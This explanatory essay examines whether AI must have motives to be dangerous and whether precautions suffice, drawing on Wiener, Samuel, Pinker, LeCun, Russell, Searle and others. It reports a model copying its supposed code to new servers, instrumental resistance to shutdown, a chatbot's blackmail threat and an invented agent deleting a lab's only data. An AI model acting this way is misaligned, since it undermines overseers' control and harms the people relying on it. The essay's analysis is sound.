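# Must AI have a will, an ego or a grievance to be dangerous, and can precautions prevent the danger?

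## What exactly is being claimed?

Artificial intelligence (AI) means computer systems that do tasks which ordinarily take human intelligence, such as writing text or finding faults in software. People have debated since the early days of computing whether such systems could become dangerous. A recurring argument is that a machine has no will, pride or grudges, so it has no reason to turn on anyone. On this view, the danger comes from people building AI badly or using it thoughtlessly, and it is manageable because thoughtlessness is an old problem with known remedies.

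That reasoning packs together three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The motive claim is that a machine is dangerous in its own right only if it acquires a will, an ego or a grievance. *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an essay on Scientific American's former blog network, gives the usual reason, which is that intelligence helps achieve goals but does not supply them. It argues that animals crave survival and rank because natural selection bred those cravings into them, and that machines have no such ancestry. The Internet Governance Project, a group that studies internet policy, says that a machine "does not have a motive or purpose of its own" and would have to be alive to defy its program. Nobody on this side denies that a person can do harm with a machine, as with a car or a rifle.

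The carelessness claim is that human negligence, rather than machine motive, is the main source of danger from AI. Love (2016), in *Fear Humans, Not Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that for the foreseeable future machines will threaten us "only when directed by humans by malice or through carelessness". Malice is not carelessness, so a person can blame humans for all the danger and still reject the carelessness claim. O'Reilly's essay *Artificial intelligence?* combines the two explanations, attributing the trouble both to what people intend and to how badly they reason about risk.

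The precaution claim is that ordinary, well-understood precautions, such as keeping copies, testing before release, limiting access and having an off switch, are enough to avoid the danger. Shah, Irpan and colleagues at the AI company Google DeepMind hold a limited version of this claim in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). They expect standard safety engineering to work about as well on an AI system's honest mistakes as on human ones. They do not extend that confidence to cases where a user or the system itself works against the developer, which take up most of their paper.

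### How the claims relate

None of the three claims implies another. Only the motive claim would be true if machines did harm only after coming to resent their makers, the makers had done everything right, and no safeguard worked. Only the carelessness claim would be true if machines wanted nothing, seven in ten of the harms they did traced to somebody's negligence, and the other three got past every known safeguard. Only the precaution claim would be true if machines without motives developed faults that no diligent engineer could have foreseen, but routine backups and an off switch kept every fault from doing lasting damage.

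Getting from the motive claim to the carelessness claim takes at least two further premises, though people treat the step as automatic. The motive claim is a conditional, so it leaves open whether machines have motives or will come to have them. Even if they never do, the danger might lie mainly in human malice, or in what Shah and colleagues call structural risks, which are harms that arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single party at fault.

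The words "only if" mean that the motive claim states a necessary condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* (2003) gives the example of a locked door. I can open it without force only if I use the key, so using the key is necessary. It need not be sufficient, since somebody may also have bolted the door from inside. The encyclopedia treats being an elephant, by contrast, as sufficient for having a trunk, which is a simplification.

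So a believer in the motive claim need not hold that every machine with a motive is dangerous. A spiteful program with no access to anything might be harmless. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about scenarios in which AI systems escape all human control. It lists a harmful propensity as one factor, but the system also needs the capability to act on it and a setting that gives it the opportunity. Because the motive claim is an "only if" claim, even a hundred cases of resentful machines doing damage would not prove it, but one clear case of a machine that is dangerous in its own right and has no motive would refute it.

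### Volition, ego and grievance

Volition is the capacity to form and act on one's own aims, rather than carry out aims set by others. Ego is regard for one's own survival, standing or power. Grievance is the sense of having been wronged, with a motive to protest or retaliate. In people, wanting, fearing death and resenting an insult all feel like something. They also show in behavior, and a machine might show the same behavior without the feelings.

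The outward sign of a will would be that a system works towards a goal nobody gave it. A chess program that sacrifices its queen may astonish its programmers, but this doesn't show a will, because the program is still playing to win, as they intended. The outward sign of an ego would be that a system resists being switched off or copies itself. Bengio and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which researchers presented a model with what they said was its own code, and the model copied it to new servers when given the opportunity. That resembles self-preservation, though a system might do the same merely because staying in operation helps it finish a task. The signs of a grievance would be complaints, threats or retaliation. One user of an early chatbot reported a message threatening blackmail and exposure, but Bengio and colleagues call that chatbot misaligned only in the sense that nobody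 had intended such output.

Technical papers use many psychological words in ways that imply less about a system's mind than ordinary usage would. Bengio and colleagues define "deception" and related terms by a system's observable outputs and their effects, and say that they assume nothing about consciousness. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) use "power-seeking" to mean a tendency to acquire resources and resist interference because doing so helps with almost any goal. They explicitly exclude political or economic ambition. When Shah and colleagues write that a system "knowingly" causes harm, they include cases where training has given it something like an instinctive bias.

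This leaves the motive claim with two readings. If volition, ego and grievance are felt states, the claim is bold: a machine that feels nothing cannot be a danger in its own right, however it behaves. If behaviour alone is enough, the claim is safer but much less informative, because any machine that pursued a harmful end would count as having a will, making the claim true by definition. The best version probably lies between the two. It holds that a dangerous machine needs aims of its own, beyond those its makers and users gave it, whether or not it feels anything. Applying this version requires deciding which aims are the machine's own, and that depends on how such systems acquire aims.

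### How a language model gets its aims

Most of the systems now in dispute are built around a language model, a program that learns from text to produce text. The model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. In the first stage of training, developers give the network an enormous amount of human writing and have it repeatedly predict what comes next. After each wrong guess, an algorithm adjusts the connections to make the next guess slightly better. The model learns grammar and geography this way, without anyone programming in the rules or facts. Human writing also contains many pleas, boasts and threats, and the model learns to continue those too.

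The second stage works by reward. People rate the model's answers, or an automatic check tests whether code runs or a sum is correct, and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to high scores. Bengio and colleagues warn that developers cannot fully predict or control the resulting behaviour. This complicates the Internet Governance Project's picture of a machine that humans program to serve specific ends, because developers choose the examples and rewards but do not write the behaviour itself. But it doesn't follow that the machine has a will of its own.

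An objective is what developers train a system to achieve, or what users instruct it to achieve, as they specified it rather than as they meant it. Love points out that the objective is easy to state in chess, and that AI could go wrong where it is hard to state. He imagines an AI in charge of the American nuclear arsenal during the Cold War. A reactor melts down, and the system mistakes the fallout for a Soviet attack. When the President orders it in a shaky voice to stand down, it infers that someone is coercing him and launches the missiles. Love offers the story as a case of human incompetence, but it is still a problem for the motive claim, because the machine ends humanity without wanting anything. A defender of the claim would have to reply that the danger came from the people who gave the machine the missiles.

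Bengio and colleagues describe experiments that showed smaller gaps of this kind. In one, feedback on their answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators but no better at being correct. The feedback was an imperfect stand-in for what the researchers wanted. In another, researchers trained a system to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the system ignored it and went to the old spot.

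An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, usually with tools such as a browser or a command line. Developers build one by wrapping software around a language model. The model proposes a step, the software carries it out and returns the result to the model, and this repeats until the task is finished or abandoned. An agent may complete a bad step before anyone has read about it, whereas a chatbot's bad advice usually does its damage only once a person acts on it.

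### The deleted data: an invented example

In an invented example, a small laboratory keeps ten years of measurements on a shared server. When the disk fills up, a technician tells an AI agent with command-line access to free some space. The agent lists the folders by size and finds that nobody has opened the largest one for months. It deletes that folder, which holds the only copy of the laboratory's data, and reports success.

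As told, this is an accident, meaning harm that nobody intended and that the agent had no information to warn it of. Shah and colleagues would call it a mistake. If the technician had wanted the data gone and used the agent to delete it, the case would be deliberate misuse. If the agent had read a note in the folder saying "only copy, do not delete" and deleted the data anyway because that freed the most space, the case would be misalignment, a mismatch between what a system pursues and what the people responsible for it want.

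The border between accident and misalignment is not sharp. Even in the original version, one could object that the agent pursued free space while the laboratory wanted free space and its data. Shah and colleagues draw the line at what the system knew, in their very broad sense of knowing. Uuk and colleagues call a system misaligned if it pursues unintended objectives. They add that alignment is sufficient but not necessary for control. In the laboratory, for example, a misaligned agent without permission to delete files could not have deleted the data. Alignment does not remove the danger of misuse either, since a perfectly obedient agent would also obey a malicious technician. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse.

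Sorting real cases is no easier. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and codes them by whether a human or an AI system caused them. For 21% of the coded risks, the cause was unclear or was an interaction between the two.

Carelessness can also enter at several points. In design, the developers may have rewarded the agent for finishing quickly and never penalised irreversible steps. In deployment, an administrator may have given it the right to delete anything on the server, with no backup in place. In use, the technician may have typed a vague order and approved the plan unread. *Astra* (2026), a scheme for assessing AI risks, similarly divides them by stage into development, deployment and usage. Accident researchers make a related distinction between active failures, which are the errors of front-line workers,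 and latent failures, which are the bad management decisions and flawed designs behind them. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations* traces this distinction to James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model. The technician is the easiest person to notice but may have contributed least. Some faults involve no carelessness at all, since a developer can test with reasonable care and still miss something.

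What caused the loss, who is to blame and whether anyone could have avoided it are different questions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher J. L. Mackie held that a cause is, at a minimum, a necessary part of a set of conditions that together suffice for the effect, though another set might also have sufficed. The vague order, the right to delete, the missing backup and the agent's choice of folder form such a set. The data would have survived if any one of them had been absent, so each can be called a cause, even though a fire could also have destroyed the data. The administrator is to blame only if they were in a position to know better. A loss can also be avoidable without being anyone's fault, if the precaution seemed pointless beforehand.

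Someone who believes AI needs motives to be dangerous would say that the agent that deleted the laboratory's data was a tool following an order. It had nothing against the laboratory and gained nothing. On this view, the agent would have been dangerous if it had cleared the folder to make room for a copy of itself or to take revenge on the technician for a slight. A critic could reply that the data are gone either way. The believer has a good answer, which is that a machine without motives fails haphazardly and stops when someone removes its permissions, while a hostile one looks for another way in. The main dispute is over whether a machine without motives might also look for another way in.

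Someone who holds the carelessness claim would name the people involved and what each failed to do, and need not take a view of the agent's inner life. The claim depends on its standard of care. If "negligence" covers every failure to foresee, every accident counts as negligence and no evidence could count against the claim. In the stronger version, the standard is what a competent administrator would have done with the knowledge available at the time.

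Someone who thinks precautions can prevent the danger would point to a second copy of the data on a disconnected drive. This is cheap, standard advice, and it would have saved the data even if the agent had acted out of spite. It would have been enough here because the agent couldn't reach the drive and didn't look for a way to.

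## Who has argued that a machine needs a will of its own to be dangerous?

The idea that a made thing turns on its maker out of resentment is older than computing. In Mary Shelley's novel *Frankenstein* (1818), a scientist brings a creature to life and abandons it in disgust. Almost everyone it meets attacks it or runs away. It kills a child, and when it next meets its maker it explains, "I am malicious because I am miserable." The creature was kind at first, so the danger comes from its grievance, though its great strength adds to it. Resentment also drives the revolt in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot". A factory makes artificial workers who want nothing and obey. A woman who pities them persuades one of the factory's scientists to make them more like people, and they come to hate their masters and exterminate them.

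In other old stories, the servant wants nothing. The sorcerer's apprentice enchants a broom to carry water, can't make it stop and nearly drowns. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, a feature for Fortune magazine, cited the apprentice and Frankenstein's monster as examples of one ancient fear. Shermer, the founding publisher of Skeptic magazine, likewise described worries about runaway AI as variations on "one of the oldest myths in history". But the two stories differ, because kindness might have disarmed Frankenstein's creature, which has a motive, but would not stop a broom that is only following orders.

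### Wiener and the machine that learns

Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In the early 1950s he wrote about machines sometimes calmly and sometimes with alarm. Samuel (1981), a computer pioneer who became Wiener's chief critic, quotes a calm passage from Wiener's paper *The Future of Automatic Machinery*. Machines were far simpler than people, Wiener wrote, so their dangers were not those of "an independent will" but "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". This combines the motive claim and the carelessness claim, and it rested on an assumption about how simple machines were. Wiener's book *The Human Use of Human Beings*, published in 1950 and again in 1954, was darker. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Tech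 Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), quotes Wiener's warning in the book that a machine able to learn would "in no way be obliged" to decide as people would have. In the 1950 edition, Wiener also warned of a new fascism that depended on machines.

By 1960, Wiener was worried about machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) begins with the popular maxim that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody put it in. People inferred from this that a machine must always stay under its maker's control, but Wiener thought they should reject both the maxim and the inference.

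Wiener's main evidence was a checkers program developed at IBM. The simplest game-playing program scores each possible move by giving fixed weights to factors such as pieces gained and mobility, then plays the highest-scoring move. A learning program also periodically reviews past games, works out which weights would have best matched the won games, and plays on with those. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such a program could beat the person who had written it. The programmer had chosen the factors but not the final weights, and could not predict the play. Wiener thought the programmer no longer had fully effective control of the machine.

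Wiener then turned to speed. Given time, people may be able to understand everything a machine does, but the machine may have finished long before then. He compared their position to that of a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because his limbs send back no information about where they are. An off switch is likewise no use to someone who learns too late that it needs pressing. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable stock before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that learned strategy from war games would try to win by the rules of the game. If those rules differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of the nation. Wiener advised being quite sure that the purpose put into a machine is the one "which we really desire".

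None of this requires a machine to want anything, and Wiener took most of his illustrations from stories like that of the broom. But he was not perfectly consistent. He included among his literal-minded magical servants the genie in the *Arabian Nights* who has vowed to kill the fisherman who frees him, though that genie is acting on a grudge rather than misreading an order. Wiener also compared machines to slaves, whose owners want them to be both clever and obedient. He wrote that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", and that many Greek philosophers must have controlled the Romans who owned them. This comes close to giving the machine a will, but it can also mean only that a master who depends on advice he cannot check is no longer really deciding.

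### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, the programmer who kept losing to the checkers program he had written for IBM, replied in *Science* four months after Wiener's article. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the core of his reply. He argued that a machine "is not a genie", does not work by magic and "does not possess a will". Apart from an occasional malfunction, nothing comes out that has not gone in. Its apparent intentions are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by the programmer's rules. Samuel said that anyone who thought otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

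The disagreement between Samuel and Wiener depends on what "put in" means. Samuel was right if it means that everything a program does traces back to code and data that people supplied, and Wiener had no need to deny this. But if it means that people foresaw what would come out, Samuel's own program was a counterexample, since he would not have lost to it if he had known what moves it would find. Burck reports Samuel's explanation that the program had no information a person could not have, but its memory, accuracy and speed let it do in seconds an analysis that would take a person years. Samuel meant this to make the machine seem less impressive, but it is also very close to Wiener's point about speed.

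In using the phrase "subsidiary intentions", Samuel conceded more than he seems to have noticed. A program told to win at checkers may come to favour some kind of position because it leads to wins, even though no one told it to. Such a preference is an instrumental goal, meaning one pursued only because it helps to achieve another. Samuel assumed that goals derived from harmless instructions would also be harmless. He offered no argument for that assumption, at least in the passages quoted most often, and later critics challenged it.

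Samuel did allow one exception in theory, a machine as complex as the brain that could act independently of people. He told Burck that the odds of building a fair copy of a brain were about the same as the odds of every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck estimated that copying the brain's cells and connections would cost over $1 quintillion, though the figures in his own article (10 billion cells at five cents, each with about 100 connections at a cent) come to roughly $10 billion. Samuel's exception matters here because it concerned neural networks, the line of work from which language models descend. Neural networks were then represented by machines such as Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron, whose connections grew stronger automatically after successful responses. Language models are nothing like copies of a brain, but their developers do not write out the rules the models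 follow, and Samuel's case against Wiener relied on the programmer having done so.

The psychologist Ulric Neisser, whom Burck also interviewed, argued the opposite, that computers could be dangerous because they have too few motives. If machines really thought as people do, he said, there would be no more reason to fear them than to fear people. But he considered computers "shallowly motivated" because they pursue only the problem they have been set, whereas a person has many motives at once, even when concentrating. Neisser thought this harmless in technical work but dangerous once computers made military, economic or moral decisions.

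### Laziness and suicide

Wiener returned to the subject in *Machines Smarter Than Men?* (1964), a U.S. News & World Report interview published three weeks before his death. Asked whether computers might get the upper hand, he said there was definitely such a danger and that it was "essentially intellectual laziness". He said people worshipped gadgets and, out of laziness or cowardice, would leave machines to decide how people used them. If machines ended up smarter than people, he said, it would be suicide, not assassination. He considered robots taking over the earth science fiction, unless people got the idea of leaving everything to "Tin Mike".

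Wiener still held the claim about carelessness from his calm paper of the early 1950s, but he no longer drew comfort from it. He had no doubt that people were already considering whether a learning machine should decide when to push the nuclear button. With the wrong definition of victory, he said, a computer could "win the war technically and destroy everything". The machine's strategy would then be one of the causes, and the blame would lie with whoever chose the definition. It is harder to say whether anyone could have avoided the disaster, because nobody had ever fought a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, so there were no experts who could say what the right definition was. Wiener proposed using computers to work out the consequences of pushing the button and leaving the decision to people.

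Samuel did not change his mind. In 1981 the mathematician P. R. Masani asked him to comment on Wiener's early paper. Samuel praised it as level-headed but accused the later Wiener of an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. In a draft passage that he left out of the final comments, he complained that Wiener's followers were "flaying the computer for man's failings". That is unfair to Wiener, who explicitly blamed people in his 1964 interview. Samuel had a better point about the record to date, since by 1981 computers had done a great deal of good and had not run amok.

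He also explained that Wiener's calm in that paper had depended on machines being far simpler than brains, and he granted that the gap had since narrowed. Yet he declared the conclusion "still valid" without saying what now supported it.

### The argument from evolution

More recent sceptics have looked for that support in biology, and Pinker (2015) gave the argument its best-known form in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*. He accused prophets of AI doom of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He argued that despots and serial killers exist because natural selection shaped certain hormone-sensitive circuits in one species of primate, and that intelligence itself does not require those circuits. He found it telling that the prophets rarely imagined AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate anyone.

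Michael Shermer repeated the point in his 2017 Scientific American column, *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*. He also argued that saying a computer will "want" to turn the world into paperclips implies that it has emotions. Two years later, the neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, published *Don't Fear the Terminator* on Scientific American's blog network. They added evidence from animals. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely without clear hierarchies, while the males fight for dominance. Orangutans are highly intelligent and mostly keep to themselves. They concluded that dominance-seeking is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence, and that even among humans, the people who seek power are seldom the most intelligent.

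Put together, the reasoning runs like this:

1. Intelligence is skill at reaching goals. It does not supply the goals.
2. The drive to dominate, where it exists, comes from natural selection.
3. Natural selection did not produce AI.
4. So AI will have no drive to dominate, unless somebody builds one in.
5. So AI will not try to take over.

Nearly everyone on both sides accepts that intelligence does not supply goals. One exception is the computer designer Danny Hillis. In *I Think, Therefore AI*, published in the same collection as Pinker's essay, Hillis (2015) predicted that thinking machines would be "ambitious, hungry for power", on the grounds that it is in the nature of intelligence to grow. He and Pinker cannot both be right, and the evidence from elephants supports Pinker. Male and female elephants are presumably about equally clever, but only the males fight for rank, so intelligence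 alone does not produce the drive for power.

But if intelligence does not make a machine ambitious, it does not make it considerate either, which is a problem for Pinker. In his 2019 chapter on Wiener's book, he discussed the fear that a machine would follow an order to the letter and ruin everything else, for example by flooding a town to keep the water behind a dam at the right level. He called such scenarios self-refuting because they need an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains but too dim to see what people meant. He argued that weighing conflicting goals and reading a speaker's intentions are part of intelligence. This is persuasive as an account of understanding, since a very capable system probably would know that the engineers did not want the town flooded. But whether it would act on that knowledge depends on its goals, which Pinker says in the same chapter are "extraneous to the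 intelligence".

### No evolution, no drives?

The step from the third line to the fourth is a fallacy. Rain wets the pavement, but the pavement may be wet even if it has not rained, because somebody may have washed a car. In the same way, evolution may produce a drive to dominate without being the only thing that can. To make the argument valid, its defenders need the stronger premise that only natural selection or deliberate design produces such drives, and they need evidence for it.

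Comparing elephants with orangutans shows how drives vary among evolved animals, but it isn't evidence about a mind that came about some other way. The orangutan example is also hard to reconcile with the subtitle of Zador and LeCun's essay in Scientific American, according to which a survival instinct "leads to the impulse to dominate others". Orangutans plainly have a survival instinct, yet Zador and LeCun describe the females as not seeking dominance at all and the males as competing only now and then.

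A better argument for the sceptics starts from how drives arise. Natural selection favoured animals that struggled to survive, because they left more offspring. Training favours whatever scores well, and a chess program isn't scored on staying alive. It is therefore reasonable to expect that a trained system won't crave survival or rank for its own sake, unless its training happens to reward something of the sort. I find this the strongest consideration on the sceptics' side, but it supports a narrower conclusion than they draw. It doesn't cover language models, which didn't go through natural selection but learned from the writings of a species that did. It also doesn't cover instrumental goals. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about badly specified objectives, says that even a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off.

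Russell put this to LeCun and Zador in a Facebook thread soon after their essay came out, and a transcript survives as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. LeCun answered that instrumental goals are "much weaker drives of behavior than hardwired objectives", and that if they were not, intelligent but unsociable animals such as orangutans would try to dominate too. The example is evidence for his view, because if power helps with almost any goal, a clever ape might be expected to notice. But an orangutan that forages alone would gain little from dominating others, and it may not plan far enough ahead to see what it could gain. Either way, LeCun was no longer claiming that an unevolved machine would have no such drives, only that they would be weak.

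Corporations make a better test case than apes, and both Russell and LeCun brought them up. Companies did not evolve by natural selection and have no hormones, yet they seek growth and influence. LeCun had said that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell countered with the fossil fuel industry, which he said foresaw global warming decades ago and outmanoeuvred everyone who tried to stop it, though nobody designed it to threaten humanity. A sceptic can fairly reply that people with evolved ambitions run the companies, and that firms also compete for survival, which is a kind of selection. LeCun replied to Russell that societies have used law to correct powerful organisations for millennia. He added that this occasionally fails, and that the failures threaten human existence more immediately than AI does.

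Pinker also looked at how artificial systems behave, observing in his 2019 chapter that no AI program had "made a move toward taking over the lab". That was fair evidence about the software of the day. By his own description, though, those systems only matched well-defined inputs to well-defined outputs, and LeCun said in the thread that essentially no AI system was yet autonomous. A program that cannot act over several steps has no opportunity to take over a lab, whatever its drives. Useful evidence has to come from agents, which developers have built since.

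By the time Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, summed up the ongoing exchange, hardly anyone was arguing about instincts. LeCun and Zador held that people would be stupid not to build in protections, and Russell doubted that anyone knew how to specify human values completely enough. Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, but that Russell was not, given the stakes. So the argument from evolution, which was supposed to show that machines would have no reason to turn on people, ended up depending on the claim that precautions would prevent the danger.

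### Torres and the ants

Even if the argument showed that AI had no drive to dominate, its last step would still need a defence, because a machine might do terrible damage without wanting to rule anyone. In *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* (2017), Émile Torres, who writes about threats to human survival, attacked this step in Shermer's Skeptic article. Torres agreed that people should not imagine AI in their own image and said that AI safety researchers constantly repeat this warning. But Torres saw the difference between human and artificial minds as a reason to worry, because people cannot count on an alien mind to behave predictably.

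Torres argued that a system far more intelligent than people, with goals even slightly different from theirs, could destroy humanity the way people building a suburb destroy the ant colonies underneath. The builders don't hate ants, but they have other plans and far more power, and the ants are in the way.

The orangutan, LeCun's favourite ape, is an even better example. People have pushed orangutans towards extinction largely by clearing forest for crops such as oil palms, and hardly anyone clearing it wants to dominate an orangutan.

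These cases show that causing harm doesn't require a grievance, or an ego in the sense of a craving for rank. They don't show that it can happen without a will, because builders and planters have aims of their own. Torres therefore needs an example in which the aim comes from outside, and uses the familiar one of a machine that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and, in obeying, treats humanity as an obstacle. A defender of the motive claim could reply, as with Love's nuclear AI, that the danger came from whoever gave the order. A critic would say that the order was innocent and that the harm came from how the machine carried it out. The example provides no evidence that a real system would behave this way. It shows that such behavior is conceivable, but Shermer's column had already quoted the engineer Alan Winfield, who called the risk improbable though "not impossible".

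Torres also answered the science writer Michael Chorost, whom Shermer had quoted as saying that an AI without feelings would be unable to want anything. Torres replied that a bulldozer with a shoe wedged against the throttle needs no feelings to wreck a city, and asked, borrowing from the mathematician Olle Häggström, whether a heat-seeking missile needs emotions to hit its target. The bulldozer is a poor example, because it goes wherever it is pointed and stops at the first solid obstacle. The missile is a good one, because it compares its course with the target's position and keeps correcting the difference, even when the target swerves. It shows that a machine can pursue a target without emotion, though not that a machine can choose its own aims, since somebody had to fire it.

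Shermer cites Pinker as an ally, but Pinker's theory of mind contradicts the view that a machine must feel something before it can pursue a goal. Pinker holds that motivation is "a kind of feedback and control", and that one can explain purpose as actions steered by the gap between the present state and a goal state. By that standard, a missile already has a purpose.

### What LeCun says now

LeCun, who has since left Facebook's parent company, Meta, for a start-up called AMI Labs, still makes the argument from evolution. ThePrint's *Why 'Godfather of AI' Yann LeCun isn't worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* (2026) reports a talk he gave near Delhi in February 2026. In it, he said people expect a superintelligence to dominate because the only intelligent creatures they know are humans, whose desire to dominate comes from being social animals that crave prestige. He said machines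 would have that desire only "if we hardwire it into them", and that of course nobody would do so.

Social life explains the difference between humans and orangutans better than testosterone does, since orangutans have testosterone too. The word "hardwire" is less apt, because it suits a machine whose designers specify its drives, whereas a language model picks up whatever drives it has largely from text written by humans, who are social animals that crave prestige.

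LeCun also expects machines to match humans in every domain eventually. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation with a Google executive, he compares scientists and their future AI systems to doctoral supervisors and students. Even if the systems are better at research, he says, "we will still be their boss". He concedes that the comparison breaks down in one place, because doctoral students are supposed to become independent. The Decoder's *Apex species humans remain in control as AI gets smarter* reports a similar forecast, in which humans keep setting the agenda because they are the ones who want to dominate. Wiener's Roman slaveholder was also the boss, but whether a clever subordinate stays subordinate depends on its having no conflicting aims. The argument from evolution was meant to establish that AI would have none, so the forecast can be no more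 secure than that argument.

He has not become more worried about the danger in general. The blog New Savanna (2026) quotes him telling the New York Times in January that he had never believed AI systems were "intrinsically dangerous". French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that at the VivaTech trade fair in Paris that year, he called people who would block the technology as too dangerous "medieval obscurantist" and compared them to those who resisted the printing press.

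Yet LeCun has become much harsher about the systems that most of the industry is building. Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026), a summary of an interview he gave at Davos in January, reports that he called agents built on language models "a recipe for disaster". The Lifeboat Foundation has posted a notice for a podcast in which he explains why he thinks language models are intrinsically unsafe. Both sources are second-hand, but they are consistent with the alternative he prefers, which Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* describes as systems that pursue explicit objectives within built-in guardrails and are therefore safe by construction.

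LeCun can consistently think that AI need not be dangerous and that one way of building it is. But he also told his audience near Delhi that a language model can only predict one word after another, so he is unlikely to think it has a will, let alone a grudge. In the conversation with Manyika, he complained that such models cannot properly predict the results of their actions, and that a system that looked brilliant can suddenly look stupid when a question falls outside its training. The disaster he has in mind is presumably a blunder. If so, one of the best-known defenders of the argument from evolution now thinks that a machine can be dangerous because of how it works, without wanting anything. He could still blame the companies that build agents this way, but then he would be defending the carelessness claim.

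## Can a machine that feels nothing still act against people?

A machine's mistake usually ends when someone notices it and takes away the machine's permissions. A machine that works around the people trying to stop it is more dangerous. Many sceptics think a machine would have to want something before it did this, but whether they are right depends on what counts as wanting.

### Wanting and feeling

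The SelfAwarePatterns blog post *Let artificial intelligence evolve?* (2016) quotes at length from a Slate article by Michael Chorost, the science writer on whom Shermer relied. Chorost argued that an entity has to be able to feel something in order to value anything. An AI that threatened humanity by tiling the Earth with solar panels would have to want the panels. When people resisted, it would have to think of countermeasures and want to carry those out too. In his view, software can't want anything, so it has "no impetus to do anything", not even to keep existing.

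Taken literally, Chorost's claim is false, because a chess program feels nothing and still moves its queen out of danger. Chorost presumably meant that a machine without feelings has no drive of its own. This again raises the dispute between Samuel and Wiener over how much of a machine's behaviour comes from its makers.

Chorost also thought a machine with feelings would be easier to live with. Shermer's column in Scientific American quotes him as saying that an AI that wants things will face "punishments from us for behaving badly". In the Slate article, he proposed letting robots evolve in a lethal environment until they had sensations, and he expected moral intuitions to follow. The blogger who quotes him agrees that an AI without wants won't try to take over the world, but points out that evolution might just as well produce something with "the morality of a shark". Punishment is also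 a weak guarantee, because a machine that can foresee it has as much reason to stop people from punishing it as to behave.

The philosopher John Searle gave a more careful version of the argument in 2014, when he reviewed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for the New York Review of Books. Searle was already famous for a thought experiment about a man who knows no Chinese but sits in a room and follows a rulebook to answer messages in Chinese. His answers convince the people outside, but he understands none of them, and Searle held that a computer running a program is in the same position. He thought a robot uprising unrealistic because "the machinery has no beliefs, desires, and motivations", as quoted in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Searle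 granted that the right behaviour is enough for flying aeroplanes or winning at chess. But he said that a malicious motivation has to be real before anyone need worry about it, and that it can't be real without consciousness.

If an unconscious machine can fly an aeroplane, it can also fly one into a mountain, so it seems that a machine could act against people without feeling malice. In *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, Hibbard (2014) replied that Searle was mistaken, because the danger lies in what a machine does, whatever goes on inside it.

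In *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, the mathematician Olle Häggström accepted for the sake of argument Searle's premise that computers have no desires, and showed that they could still act as if they did. A computer could have unfelt counterparts of desires that steer its behaviour in the same way. Häggström calls these z-desires, with a "z" for "zombie". For example, a strong chess program that learns by playing itself may come to give a high value to having both rooks on the c-file, though no programmer told it to. It then has a z-desire to put its rooks there, and its opponent has to deal with them just as if the desire were real.

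Searle was offering reassurance about what will happen. His defenders could make the narrower argument that a machine without consciousness cannot be malicious in the way a murderer is, so nobody could sensibly blame it. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that the machine won't harm people.

Daniel Dennett, another philosopher, set a much lower bar for wanting. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. We can work from its physics, as a cook does in predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. We can work from its design, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. Or we can treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and desire in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett called this the intentional stance. It works on people and also on chess computers. For example,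 we can predict that a chess computer won't take a knight if it sees that it would lose a rook by doing so. Dennett held that anything whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and in detail is a believer in the fullest sense. He applied the method even to a thermostat, and he reported an electrician's advice that lightning always wants the best way to ground but can be tricked into taking another.

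Most people would stop attributing wants well before they got to lightning. But the motive claim is doubtful whether Searle or Dennett is right. If Searle is right, few things want anything, but a machine can do the same damage with z-desires. If Dennett is right, a machine that works against people does want something, but so does a thermostat, and the machine's lack of feelings is no reassurance. The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* makes this point with the heat-seeking missile, observing that nobody being chased by one would be relieved to remember that machines can't have goals. Bostrom took no side. MIRI quotes a passage from his book that is "noncommittal regarding qualia", the felt qualities of experience.

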